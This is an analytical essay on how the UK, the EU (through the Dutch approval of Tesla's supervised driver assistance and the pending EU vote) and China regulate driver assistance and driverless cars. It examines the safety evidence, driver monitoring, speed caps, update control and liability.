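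The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, but it puts more emphasis on who is responsible for the car. A company must become an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and a person in the driving seat is generally not liable for driving offences while the system is in control. The Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government first planned to have the Act's rules in operation in 2026 but has postponed them to late 2027.

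### Are public roads a laboratory?

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues that the EU regulation lets driverless cars onto the road without ever resolving the uncertainty about them. Eriksson extends Burrell's three sources of opacity to behaviour that emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. One example is the queue of Waymo cars waiting for help in San Francisco. Each car's request was reasonable by itself, and inspecting any single car would not have revealed the traffic jam.

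According to Eriksson, European regulators have responded by limiting where the cars may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components, and moving much of the testing to public roads and to the period after approval. The boundary between testing and use then disappears, and the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

The regulation's text supports much of this. Once the authority is satisfied with the evidence, the regulation treats the remaining risk as acceptable for putting the vehicle into service, but the company stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. The company must also use data from the road to support some of the assumptions behind its approval. Driving before the cars are in service can't confirm that they meet the suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours.

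The usual defence is that nobody can learn about rare events any other way, so the best policy is to start with a few cars, watch them closely and add more if all goes well. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, similarly describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

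Staged exposure works for fairly common harms. At the human crash rate in Waymo's American comparison, cars averaging 15 mph would have about one injury crash every 17,700 hours. The Gothenburg company would need about 53,000 hours without an injury crash to show that its cars do better. Driving 16 hours a day, ten cars would take 11 months to reach that total, and 200 cars would take 17 days.

It works much less well for deaths. If a fault killed someone once in a million hours, ten times the suggested limit, ten cars would take 17 years on average to reveal it, so the first stage would almost certainly end without a warning. With 200 cars, the first death would come after about ten months on average. By then, the company might have retrained the network several times, and the hours driven by earlier versions would be weaker evidence about the current one. A small first stage therefore protects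 people from common faults, but rare ones will usually appear only after the fleet has grown.

Assessors can also study rare events away from public roads. On a closed street, they can repeatedly switch off traffic lights, cut a car's connection or send a child-sized dummy out from behind a van. Companies can also learn from each other's incidents if authorities share the reports. But the defenders are right that some exposure on public roads is unavoidable, because it is the only way to discover events that nobody has thought of and to see how other people adapt to driverless cars.

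Eriksson's criticism is strongest when applied to how the experiment is run. In a drug trial, participants give consent, and researchers agree in advance on results that would make them stop. Robotaxi passengers also choose to take part, but pedestrians have no way to opt out of sharing the street with the cars. The EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles caps the size of the experiment, but the limit doesn't depend on a fleet's safety record. The regulation doesn't require a fleet to start smaller, or to shrink if its crash rate passes a set level.

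Sweden could add such conditions through its own rules on local services. It might allow 20 cars at first, then 80, then 200, and decide beforehand which events would halt the expansion. It could also publish the results. Under the EU regulation, the annual reports go to the authorities and the Commission, but there is no requirement to share them with Gothenburg's residents.

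## The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance and the pending European vote

Europe approves driver assistance and driverless cars under different rules. The main rules for driver assistance are in UN Regulation 171, which limits what a car may do while a person supervises it. FSD exceeds several of these limits, so Tesla applied for an exemption in the Netherlands, where the vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on April 10, 2026. EU countries may vote on December 15 on whether to allow it throughout the bloc. In making the case for approval, Tesla and RDW both rely heavily on the argument that a closely monitored driver makes the system safe even if the network sometimes errs.

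### How the exemption works

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, lets a national authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is at first valid only in that country, though other countries may recognise it. The authority then asks the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. According to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the national approvals lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

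A yes vote would also affect other carmakers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, explains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171 itself. The vote on one company's product would in effect set policy on hands-free driving in general. ETSC objects to the committee meeting in private.

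Tesla asked for five exemptions and published its evidence for them in an online dashboard, *Article 39*. The table combines the first two exemptions, which cover highways and other roads.

| What Tesla wants to be allowed | Tesla's main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free driving, with manoeuvres that the car starts itself | 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road | The data come from North America, and drivers choose when to use FSD |
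| Starting a manoeuvre even if the car has just warned an inattentive driver | A warning came in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of lane changes | The count misses inattentive drivers whom the monitoring failed to notice |
| Cornering harder than the rules allow | 55% to 75% fewer hard-cornering events than manually driven Teslas | The rule limits assistance systems, not people |
| Exceeding the detected speed limit to match traffic | At or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed samples | The surrounding traffic may be speeding too |

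Tesla's argument that a network trained to imitate good drivers is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" is only partly convincing. Most of the exemptions concern things that anyone can observe from outside the network, such as the car's speed and whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Separate software could enforce limits on these whatever the network planned, and Tesla has since accepted tighter limits on both. Blocking a lane change halfway through planning is harder, because the car then needs another safe path. Even there, the obstacle is that the rule might make the driving worse, and Tesla would have to show this by testing the car with and without the rule.

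Tesla's published comparisons are between FSD and manual driving, but the exemption depends on whether the car is as safe as one that follows Regulation 171. Tesla could test this more directly by giving randomly chosen customers a version that requires hands on the wheel and comparing their crashes and near misses with those of hands-free drivers. Random selection would also remove the bias from drivers choosing when to switch FSD on, which Tesla acknowledges its fleet data can't rule out.

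### What RDW tested

RDW and Tesla began a joint test programme about 18 months before the approval. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June 2026, RDW spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It made more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment and also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

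RDW approved version 2026.3.6, and its assessment covered more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain legally responsible. RDW required Tesla to report on the system's safety every month for the time being, instead of once a year.

RDW hasn't explained its conclusion in enough detail for outsiders to check it. The June explanation gives the number of test runs but not how many the car failed, what counted as a failure or how large the safety difference was. In April, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring of the driver, but in June it wrote "at least as safe as". The weaker claim is enough for Article 39, but RDW didn't explain the change. RDW describes comparing data from Teslas with and without FSD, which can't show how FSD compares with assistance systems from BMW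 or Ford.

Tesla has published more test results than RDW has. On fixed routes in six European cities, it recorded more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crossings. It reports a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. The rate was lower at roundabouts, where the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests and failed about 77. These failures may have been minor, but at that rate a commuter who crosses four roundabouts a day would experience a failure about every three weeks, which is rare enough that the driver could stop expecting one.

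### Why the European evidence is thin

In another study, Tesla reports that FSD drove about 793,000 miles in eight European countries, supervised by Tesla's own engineering drivers, with no major or minor collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". In Tesla's American figures, manually driven Teslas with active safety features have roughly one major collision per 3 million miles off the highway, which is about 0.26 collisions per 793,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 77% chance of driving the same distance without a major collision.

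When collisions are this rare, more frequent events can help in assessing safety. Tesla reports that automatic emergency braking activated 77% to 97% less often with FSD in Europe than with manual driving. But engineering drivers may take over before emergency braking is needed. And if the emergency braking relies on the same cameras as FSD, an obstacle that both systems miss won't trigger the braking, so it won't appear in the count.

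Customers' driving offers a larger sample. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW, which doesn't define "relevant". *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla had recently counted three collisions in 7 million kilometres of non-highway driving in the Netherlands. These may have been minor, or other drivers may have caused them. With only three collisions, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about one per 800,000 kilometres to one per 11 million.

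The distance driven in the Dutch record is too short to reveal much about deaths. Even at the average American death rate, 24 million kilometres would produce only about 0.16 deaths. The drivers were also new to FSD, since each car had covered an average of about 600 kilometres with it. Drivers may be less careful after a year than in their first two months.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

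In June 2026, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla had given misleading safety figures to European regulators. Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024, early in the approval process, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Tesla's leaders have used such figures to claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers.

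One error was to compare different kinds of crash. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reported that when Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared airbag crashes in Teslas with airbag crashes in all vehicles, Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three times. Even that comparison favours Tesla, because its cars are 4.1 years old on average, while the average car in the United States is 12.8 years old.

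RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW's defence is reasonable but limited. It says it compared FSD test cars in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked FSD, which avoids the problem of comparing FSD with older cars. The Reuters findings are therefore more damaging to Tesla's public claims than to the approval, but only RDW and Tesla can confirm this while the comparison remains unpublished.

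RDW says that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information and that it can't always release details. *Tesla Seeks to Keep FSD Safety Data Confidential; European Regulators Refuse* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that Tesla, in emails from April 2025, asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" disclose any documents about FSD. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) also describes internal emails that show Tesla pressuring RDW during the review.

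Tesla's dashboard weakens the case for keeping everything secret. If Tesla can publish its pass rate at roundabouts without helping competitors, RDW could probably publish the equivalent figure from its own tests. Tesla's detailed report on driver monitoring might show people how to fool the system, but RDW could withhold those passages and still publish how often the monitoring missed a distracted driver.

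### American investigations and European software

Six days after the approval, ETSC asked RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). One was whether RDW had known about NHTSA's investigations of FSD and what Tesla had done in the European version about the problems under investigation. RDW had already said in its April explanation that cars in Europe use different software and that the American version is "NOT comparable" to the European one.

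The two versions differ, and a fault at an American junction may not exist in Europe. But the argument also weakens Tesla's own case, because nearly all of its evidence on collision rates comes from North America. Tesla recorded about 1.9 billion miles of FSD driving there in 2025, roughly 2,500 times the 756,000 or so it recorded in Europe. Those collision rates can help show that the European version is safe only if the two versions are similar enough to compare, in which case the American crashes are relevant too.

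RDW can avoid the contradiction by relying only on European data, as it says it did in its comparison, but it then has far less evidence about rare failures. It would be better to treat each problem separately. Glare probably affects both versions, because both run on cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer and rely on cameras. RDW could test for it by driving towards a stationary target in low sun. For red lights, Tesla could run the European software on recordings from the American junctions and report how often it planned to cross. Bad results would be a clear warning, though good ones wouldn't prove that the software handles European red lights, because lights and road layouts differ.

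ETSC's other main objection is that nobody has shown any benefit. It cites 2024 IIHS research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In its June *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC argues that the system should have to improve on the emergency braking and lane-keeping technology that EU law already requires, without creating new risks.

The first demand is stricter than the law, since Article 39 requires equal safety, not an improvement. ETSC has a stronger case when it asks RDW to support its own statement that correct use of FSD makes "a positive contribution to road safety". That statement is also limited to correct use, and a system that is safe when drivers follow the instructions could still be dangerous in the way drivers actually use it.

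### The driver as a safeguard

In Europe, FSD uses several sensors to check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a series of warnings, and if this continues, it eventually blocks the system for a time. According to RDW, this monitoring makes it impossible to read a newspaper while driving.

Tesla builds its safety argument on the same idea. It writes that the safety of FSD "is not contingent on flawless performance" and that judging the system by its manoeuvres alone would be a mistake. If so, the driver acts as a kind of runtime check, and regulators have to establish how reliable that check is when they approve the system. Researchers can measure how often people notice a failure and how quickly they respond.

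According to Tesla's dashboard, only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a driver monitoring warning. That is still about 13 million lane changes, and in about 3 million of them the car had specifically asked the driver to look at the road. The dashboard also shows that drivers had 67% fewer signs of fatigue with FSD than when driving manually. But drivers who feel tired may behave differently, and if the detector partly relies on how a person steers, it has less information when the car is steering.

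The third finding, from Europe, is that in more than 90% of lane changes, drivers checked a mirror, a window or the screen before the car crossed the line. Tesla concludes that FSD doesn't make drivers complacent, but these were its engineering drivers, whose job was to watch the system. A much better test would study ordinary owners who have used FSD for hundreds of commutes.

A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it. If the car starts to pull out in front of a cyclist, a driver who sees it happening may still wait to intervene because the car has always stopped before. ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed this kind of overconfidence over days, weeks and months. It also asked whether the monitoring detects a phone in the driver's hand and how hands-free driving affects reaction times. In each extra half second before the driver reacts,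 the car travels about 7 metres at 50 km/h and 18 metres at 130 km/h.

Experiments suggest that what people believe about a system affects how they supervise it. In a study reported by Fortune (2020), researchers told some drivers that they were using "AutonoDrive" and others that they were using "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group spent 30% more time with their hands off the wheel. They were also much more likely to need more than five seconds to respond when the system prompted them to take control. A car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in five seconds. Tesla's change of name in Europe, from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving, is therefore a safety measure, although it won't undo the confidence that drivers gain from months of smooth driving.

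### The finding on Ford BlueCruise

This safeguard failed in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of early 2024, in which neither driver braked or steered. According to ETSC, the NTSB concluded on March 31, 2026, ten days before the Dutch approval, that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to the crashes.

BlueCruise is the closest precedent for FSD in Europe. RDW mentions that Ford received an Article 39 approval for hands-free driving on motorways. But BlueCruise is a different product, and two crashes can't show how often drivers rely on it too much. FSD also works on city streets, where a driver may have much less time to react. A pedestrian can step out 15 metres ahead, while a stationary car on a straight motorway is often visible from hundreds of metres away. But speeds are lower in cities, and frequent junctions may keep drivers more alert than an empty motorway does.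 Only data on European customers can show which effect is stronger.

Those data may be hard to obtain, because Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate such crashes. ETSC points out in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that several European countries already allow BlueCruise on motorways and that nobody there examines its performance in the same way. It asked the Commission to postpone the vote on FSD until the questions raised in the United States had been publicly answered.

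RDW can investigate further and take measures against Tesla, and the monthly reports should show a sharp rise in crashes. But when a crash raises doubts about the approval, RDW has to judge its own decision. A separate investigator could examine both the car and the approval, then publish its findings. It could also spot a pattern across several countries. If six countries each had one crash in glare, for example, each national authority might put its own crash down to bad luck.

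### Capping the speed

FSD in Europe originally let drivers set the car to go up to 50% above the speed limit, using a function Tesla calls Speed Offset. Another function, Contextual Max Speed, adjusts the car's speed to the traffic around it. ETSC argued that the offset breached UN and EU rules and asked governments to reject both functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Tesla answered that the driver remains in control and can take over at any time, InsideEVs reported.

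On November 3, 2026, RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to cut FSD's speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, so a driver who wants to speed has to choose it again on every trip. The other speed functions are off by default. According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW found that the changes would have no unexpected effects and left the original approval unchanged.

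If $L$ is the speed limit that the car detects and $m$ is the margin, the highest speed the driver can select is

$$v_{\max}=(1+m)\,L$$

On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the cut makes a large difference. Suppose the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². A car travelling at the limit stops in 19 metres. The last column shows how fast a car with a higher setting would still be going after those 19 metres.

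| Margin | Highest speed | Stopping distance | Speed after 19 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 km/h | 19 m | 0 km/h |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 22 m | 26 km/h |
| 50% | 75 km/h | 38 m | 62 km/h |

Bounding an opaque system's output is attractive mainly because nobody needs to understand the network to impose or check such a limit. Tesla can cap the speed with a few lines of ordinary code, and an assessor can test the cap by driving the car past a speed sign with a measuring device on board. The test stays valid when Tesla retrains the network, as long as the code that enforces the limit remains in place.

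But the car has to detect the speed limit correctly. If it detects a limit of 80 km/h on a 50 km/h street, it could drive at 88 km/h with the 10% setting, and at 80 km/h even with the margin at zero. An assessor therefore has to test how current the car's maps are and how well it reads signs, including in rain and at roadworks.

The 10% cap may also not cover every function that sets the car's speed. 凤凰网 describes it as a limit on the offset that the driver sets, while Jakobi describes it as a limit on how far the car may exceed the speed limit. If Contextual Max Speed can exceed the speed limit by more than 10% once the driver switches it on, Jakobi's description is wrong. A single cap on the car's speed, whichever function sets it, would remove the doubt.

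Tesla argues for matching traffic because a car moving much more slowly than the vehicles around it can also be dangerous. In Tesla's study of 708 European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit, the car almost never drove faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. That is a weak standard, since the fastest vehicle may be far above the limit. A regulator may reasonably decide that the car should obey the speed limit instead.

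Tesla made a smaller change of this kind to the US version of FSD in 2023. As part of a recall, it removed the option to exceed the speed limit by a fixed amount and kept only the percentage option, according to a document published by NHTSA. A fixed margin of 20 km/h would allow 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, whereas a 10% margin would allow 33 km/h.

Speed is unusually easy to limit because the car can measure it directly and the law sets a maximum. A rule against running red lights is just as clear, but to enforce it, software has to recognise the light and know which lane it applies to.

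### The position before December 15

Twelve of the 27 EU countries have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Countries that have recognised the Dutch approval may not vote in favour. Estonia allowed FSD because drivers stay responsible when using it, but was still undecided about the EU vote in June, according to Just Auto.

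Germany hasn't recognised the approval, but its transport minister backs it for the whole EU (Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Germany's conditions were the new name and the 10% cap, and Tesla has met both. As the EU's most populous country, Germany adds more towards the 65% population threshold than several small countries combined. If Germany and all twelve others vote yes, Tesla will still need at least two more countries.

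Sweden may vote no. In June, a Swedish official expected its representative to support approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). A cut to 10% doesn't meet that condition or resolve ETSC's legal objection, because the car can still exceed the limit by design. At the committee's meeting in May, Nordic officials also asked about winter safety (EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*). The speed cap may make driving on ice safer, but it isn't evidence that the network recognises ice.

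The Commission is preparing a draft decision, and the December agenda is the first to list a possible vote. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the meeting moved from December 1 to December 7 and then to December 15 without a stated reason. In a letter that Jakobi describes, the Commission wrote that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. Matta, in *Tesla FSD*, reported on December 4 that the Commission was still asking for these changes.

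The public doesn't know what these changes are. The Netherlands submitted a revised list on November 10. Tesla has already added earlier attention warnings and a requirement that drivers hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Like the speed cap, these measures limit how people can use the system but don't change how the network drives. Outsiders could test them in an afternoon. If the remaining concerns are about how the car handles roundabouts or glare, Tesla may have to retrain the network, and RDW would need new tests of the driving itself.

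The countries that have already recognised the approval have a practical reason to vote yes, since their drivers would otherwise lose the system within six months. They could ask for something in return, such as publication of RDW's test results and the monthly crash reports. In June, ETSC asked governments to wait for evidence from Dutch roads (Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026)), and RDW should have about eight months of that evidence by December.

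## China's rules for driver assistance and driverless cars

Dozens of carmakers in China were selling driver assistance systems before the country had binding safety rules for them, whereas Europe is deciding on one company's system. In early 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China could steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision, and more than 30% could also follow a navigation route, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). By then, several carmakers, including XPeng and Li Auto, had moved to end-to-end networks. The government tightened control after a fatal crash in 2025, and it now has more say than American or European regulators over software updates for cars already sold.

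### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete divider on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three university students. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reported that roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lane. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's driver assistance for highways. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Kills Three* (2025) reported that it was the base model, which relied on cameras and lacked the lidar of the more expensive versions.

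Xiaomi published part of the car's log, which KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* summarises. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over within a second, and three seconds later the car hit the divider at 97 km/h.

By these figures, the car was at most about 120 metres from the divider when it gave the warning. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² would need about 135 metres to stop from that speed, and would have hit the divider at nearly 50 km/h. The actual driver reacted faster but slowed much less. The warning therefore left too little margin even for an attentive driver, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

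The log doesn't show why the warning came so late. It records the timing of events but not how the software planned its path, so it also isn't evidence against end-to-end driving in particular.

### Advertising, public testing and updates

The crash put pressure on the whole industry, because assisted driving had become a big selling point for dozens of carmakers, as TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) noted. On April 16, 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which approves vehicles for sale, called in the carmakers' representatives and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits clearly and stop exaggerating what it could do.

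Reuters reported stricter instructions from the same meeting. Carmakers were to drop terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from their advertising and stop using remote updates to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars without approval. This would end the practice of giving unfinished software to thousands of volunteer owners, who then find its faults on public roads.

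Regulators had begun to control updates before the crash. In February 2025, MIIT and the market regulator told makers to file remote updates with the government and to follow the recall procedure when an update repairs a safety defect. The recall requirement prevents a maker from correcting a dangerous fault without leaving a public record.

### Two mandatory standards

In 2026 the government issued mandatory national standards, which are a stronger basis for regulating an industry than instructions given at a meeting. Makers may not produce or sell vehicles that fail to meet the standards. The driver assistance standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has separate requirements for basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems, and systems that follow a navigation route. Assessors use track tests, road tests and document checks, according to 新华社's *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布*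 (2026).

According to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, the April 2026 draft requires the car to check continuously whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. Its warnings must escalate from a prompt to a demand to take over immediately. The draft also covers lane changes, junctions, roundabouts, data recording and choosing where to stop in an emergency. A maker that relies on simulation must show that the results are credible.

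Under the draft, new models must meet all the requirements within 13 months of the standard taking effect, and already approved models within 25 months. If the final text kept these periods, existing models that don't meet the requirements could stay on sale until early 2029. China Daily (2026) reported that the public had one week to comment on the draft.

The standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, was reported in August 2026 and takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 but not automated parking. According to MIIT's account in 北京青年报's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver and must not create unreasonable risk. If the driver doesn't respond to a Level 3 system's request to take over, the system must bring the vehicle to the safest state it can.

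Approval depends on an audit of the maker's safety management, a review of its safety file, and confirmation tests by an independent laboratory. The laboratory combines track tests, road tests and simulation, using three existing national test standards. MIIT's account gives no maximum crash rate, so any firm pass marks must come from the individual tests. The attentive-driver benchmark is as hard to measure here as it is under the UN rules.

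A separate standard will require automatic emergency braking on light vehicles from January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*. The braking system could act as a check on an opaque driving network. But it would help in a crash like Xiaomi's only if it could detect a concrete divider, in addition to cars and pedestrians, and didn't miss the same obstacles as the network.

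### What the rules reach inside the car

Most of these requirements treat the driving software as a black box.

| Requirement | What it concerns | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings when a driver looks away or lets go of the wheel | Behaviour | Whether and when the car warns a test driver |
| Safe driving at junctions, and a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond | Behaviour | Track, road and simulation results |
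| Safety management from design to use on the road | The maker's processes | Records of who found a fault and who approved the release |
| Simulation, track and road testing during development | The maker's processes | Test plans and results |
| Data recording | Evidence after a crash | Whether the car saves the required data |
| Guides to developing and testing end-to-end models (drafts) | The model and how the maker builds it | Nothing yet, as the guides are neither final nor binding |

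The drafts in the last row are the closest China has come to regulating how the model itself works. A committee published six of them on November 10, 2026, with comments due a month later, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and consulted experts in China. One draft covers the development of end-to-end models, and another covers the testing of systems built on them. Even the final versions would be voluntary guidance, so a maker could meet both mandatory standards without being able to explain its network's decisions, such as a failure to brake.

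Rules on data recording are further along. A mandatory standard for driving-mode recorders in automated cars took effect in January 2026. The government has also begun drafting a standard that would have cars with driver assistance or automated driving report safety events to a national platform through their makers. If the platform also collected mileage, this could reduce the gaps in detection that make American crash counts hard to compare.

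### Level 3 permits and liability

China approved its first two Level 3 cars, a Changan Deepal and an Arcfox Alpha S, on December 15, 2025, before the mandatory standard existed. They received special number plates later that month. MIIT limited the Changan to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing and the Arcfox to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. The authorities can widen these operating domains step by step.

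Cities add their own conditions for cars with no one on board to supervise. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require one remote safety officer for each such car in testing or demonstration use, though with permission one officer may cover up to three. A fleet of 300 would then need at least 100 officers, who could answer 200 requests a minute if each took 30 seconds. That would make a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco much less likely, but the staffing would be expensive for a large commercial service.

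National law doesn't yet specify who is responsible for a traffic violation by an automated car. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while the system is active. A manufacturer that blamed something else would have to prove it. This is a sensible way to deal with opacity, because a manufacturer that can't explain its network's behaviour would remain responsible for the violation.

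The draft leaves responsibility unclear when the system hands control to the driver. Suppose a Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over one second before it reaches a red light, and the driver touches the brake just as the car crosses the line. The system may no longer count as active, although it caused the problem. The American crash-reporting order avoids this by counting any system that was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. A similar rule in Chinese law would stop makers from escaping responsibility through a late handover.

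In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court advised judges to apply existing traffic and product liability law to compensation claims. If a defect in a driver assistance system and a driver's mistake together cause harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and the maker or seller. Courts can order companies to hand over complete event records, and can provide remedies for false claims about how automated a car is. But a victim relying on product liability must still show a defect, and the records may reveal only that the car didn't brake.

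### Enforcement so far

Investigators have already used such records in an official inquiry into another crash. In October 2025 a Changan car hit a heavy truck on an expressway at about 4 a.m., killing three people. According to Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026), the logs showed that the driver had switched on the assistance system at 3:59:34 and had both hands off the wheel from 4:00:00 to 4:00:13. The inquiry blamed distracted driving and illegal parking.

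That conclusion may be right, but it leaves open why the system didn't avoid the truck and what it did during the 13 seconds when the driver wasn't holding the wheel. At 100 km/h a car covers 360 metres in that time. The new rules on hands-off warnings address the second question. If an inquiry stops at the driver's mistake, the maker has little reason to investigate why the system didn't avoid the truck.

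In August 2026 four government agencies began a one-year inspection campaign. They are checking, among other things, whether makers have tested their driving functions properly, whether advertising matches what the cars can do, and whether companies keep the logs investigators need. The campaign is evidence that the government intends to enforce its rules, but it doesn't yet show whether makers obey them.

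The same agencies proposed tougher testing in October. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, makers would have to complete at least 30,000 km of reliability testing and at least a year of environmental testing that includes two winters and a summer. The seasonal requirement could expose cameras that fail in snow or low sun. But 30,000 km is far too short to show that a network drives safely. If a car covered that distance without a dangerous error, its maker could be 95% confident only that such errors happen less than once every 10,000 km.

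Companies have publicly welcomed at least part of the new system. Rao Qing of Momenta, which develops driving software, said in China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) that the automated driving standard begins a phase in which large-scale business depends on safety and clear benchmarks. A common minimum standard also protects careful makers from rivals who save money by testing less.

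A critic could object that the government is promoting the industry it regulates. In September 2026, MIIT and eight other agencies issued a plan that aims for large-scale use of automated driving by 2030. The plan also calls for automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers, which goes beyond the mandatory standard. Publishing crash rates and test failures would let outsiders judge whether progress on safety was keeping pace with adoption.

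### Why control of updates matters

Advance tests cover only the version that the laboratory received. If the maker then releases a retrained network every month, customers will have driven a dozen untested versions within a year. If makers must file each update, the government at least learns which versions exist and when they reached the road, while an approval requirement lets it stop a version before release.

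China applies stricter requirements to higher levels of automation. Since 2021, the industry ministry (MIIT) has barred carmakers from adding or changing automated driving functions by remote update without approval. A mandatory standard on software updates, similar to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since July 2026.

Updating less often also lets the maker gather more evidence about each version. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 1,000 km a month with the system on, for a total of 100 million km. If nobody dies in the first month, the maker can be 95% confident that the death rate is below one per 33 million km. After three months on the same version with no deaths, that limit falls to one per 100 million km. If the maker retrained the system every month, the evidence would be out of date before this much had accumulated.

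Delaying an update can cause crashes when the version already on the road is dangerous. If that version causes one serious crash per 10 million km, a fleet that drives 100 million km a month will have about ten such crashes for each month that the corrected version waits for approval. Makers can fairly argue from this for a fast route for urgent fixes, but not for releasing every routine improvement without review.

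Regulators have less control over what an update changes than over when it is released, because a filing contains the maker's own description of the update. A maker may honestly describe an update as "smoother driving at roundabouts" because that is what its engineers wanted, even though the retrained network also brakes later for cyclists.

Shanghai's rules show how hard it is to separate minor software updates from major ones. During demonstration operation, a city working group must approve updates before companies install them. Earlier stages of testing have a lighter procedure for updates that don't materially alter the software's architecture, add functions or change the operating conditions. A retrained end-to-end network could qualify for this procedure even if every weight had changed. Shanghai could close this gap by requiring the same side-by-side comparison of old and new versions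 that would help European authorities.
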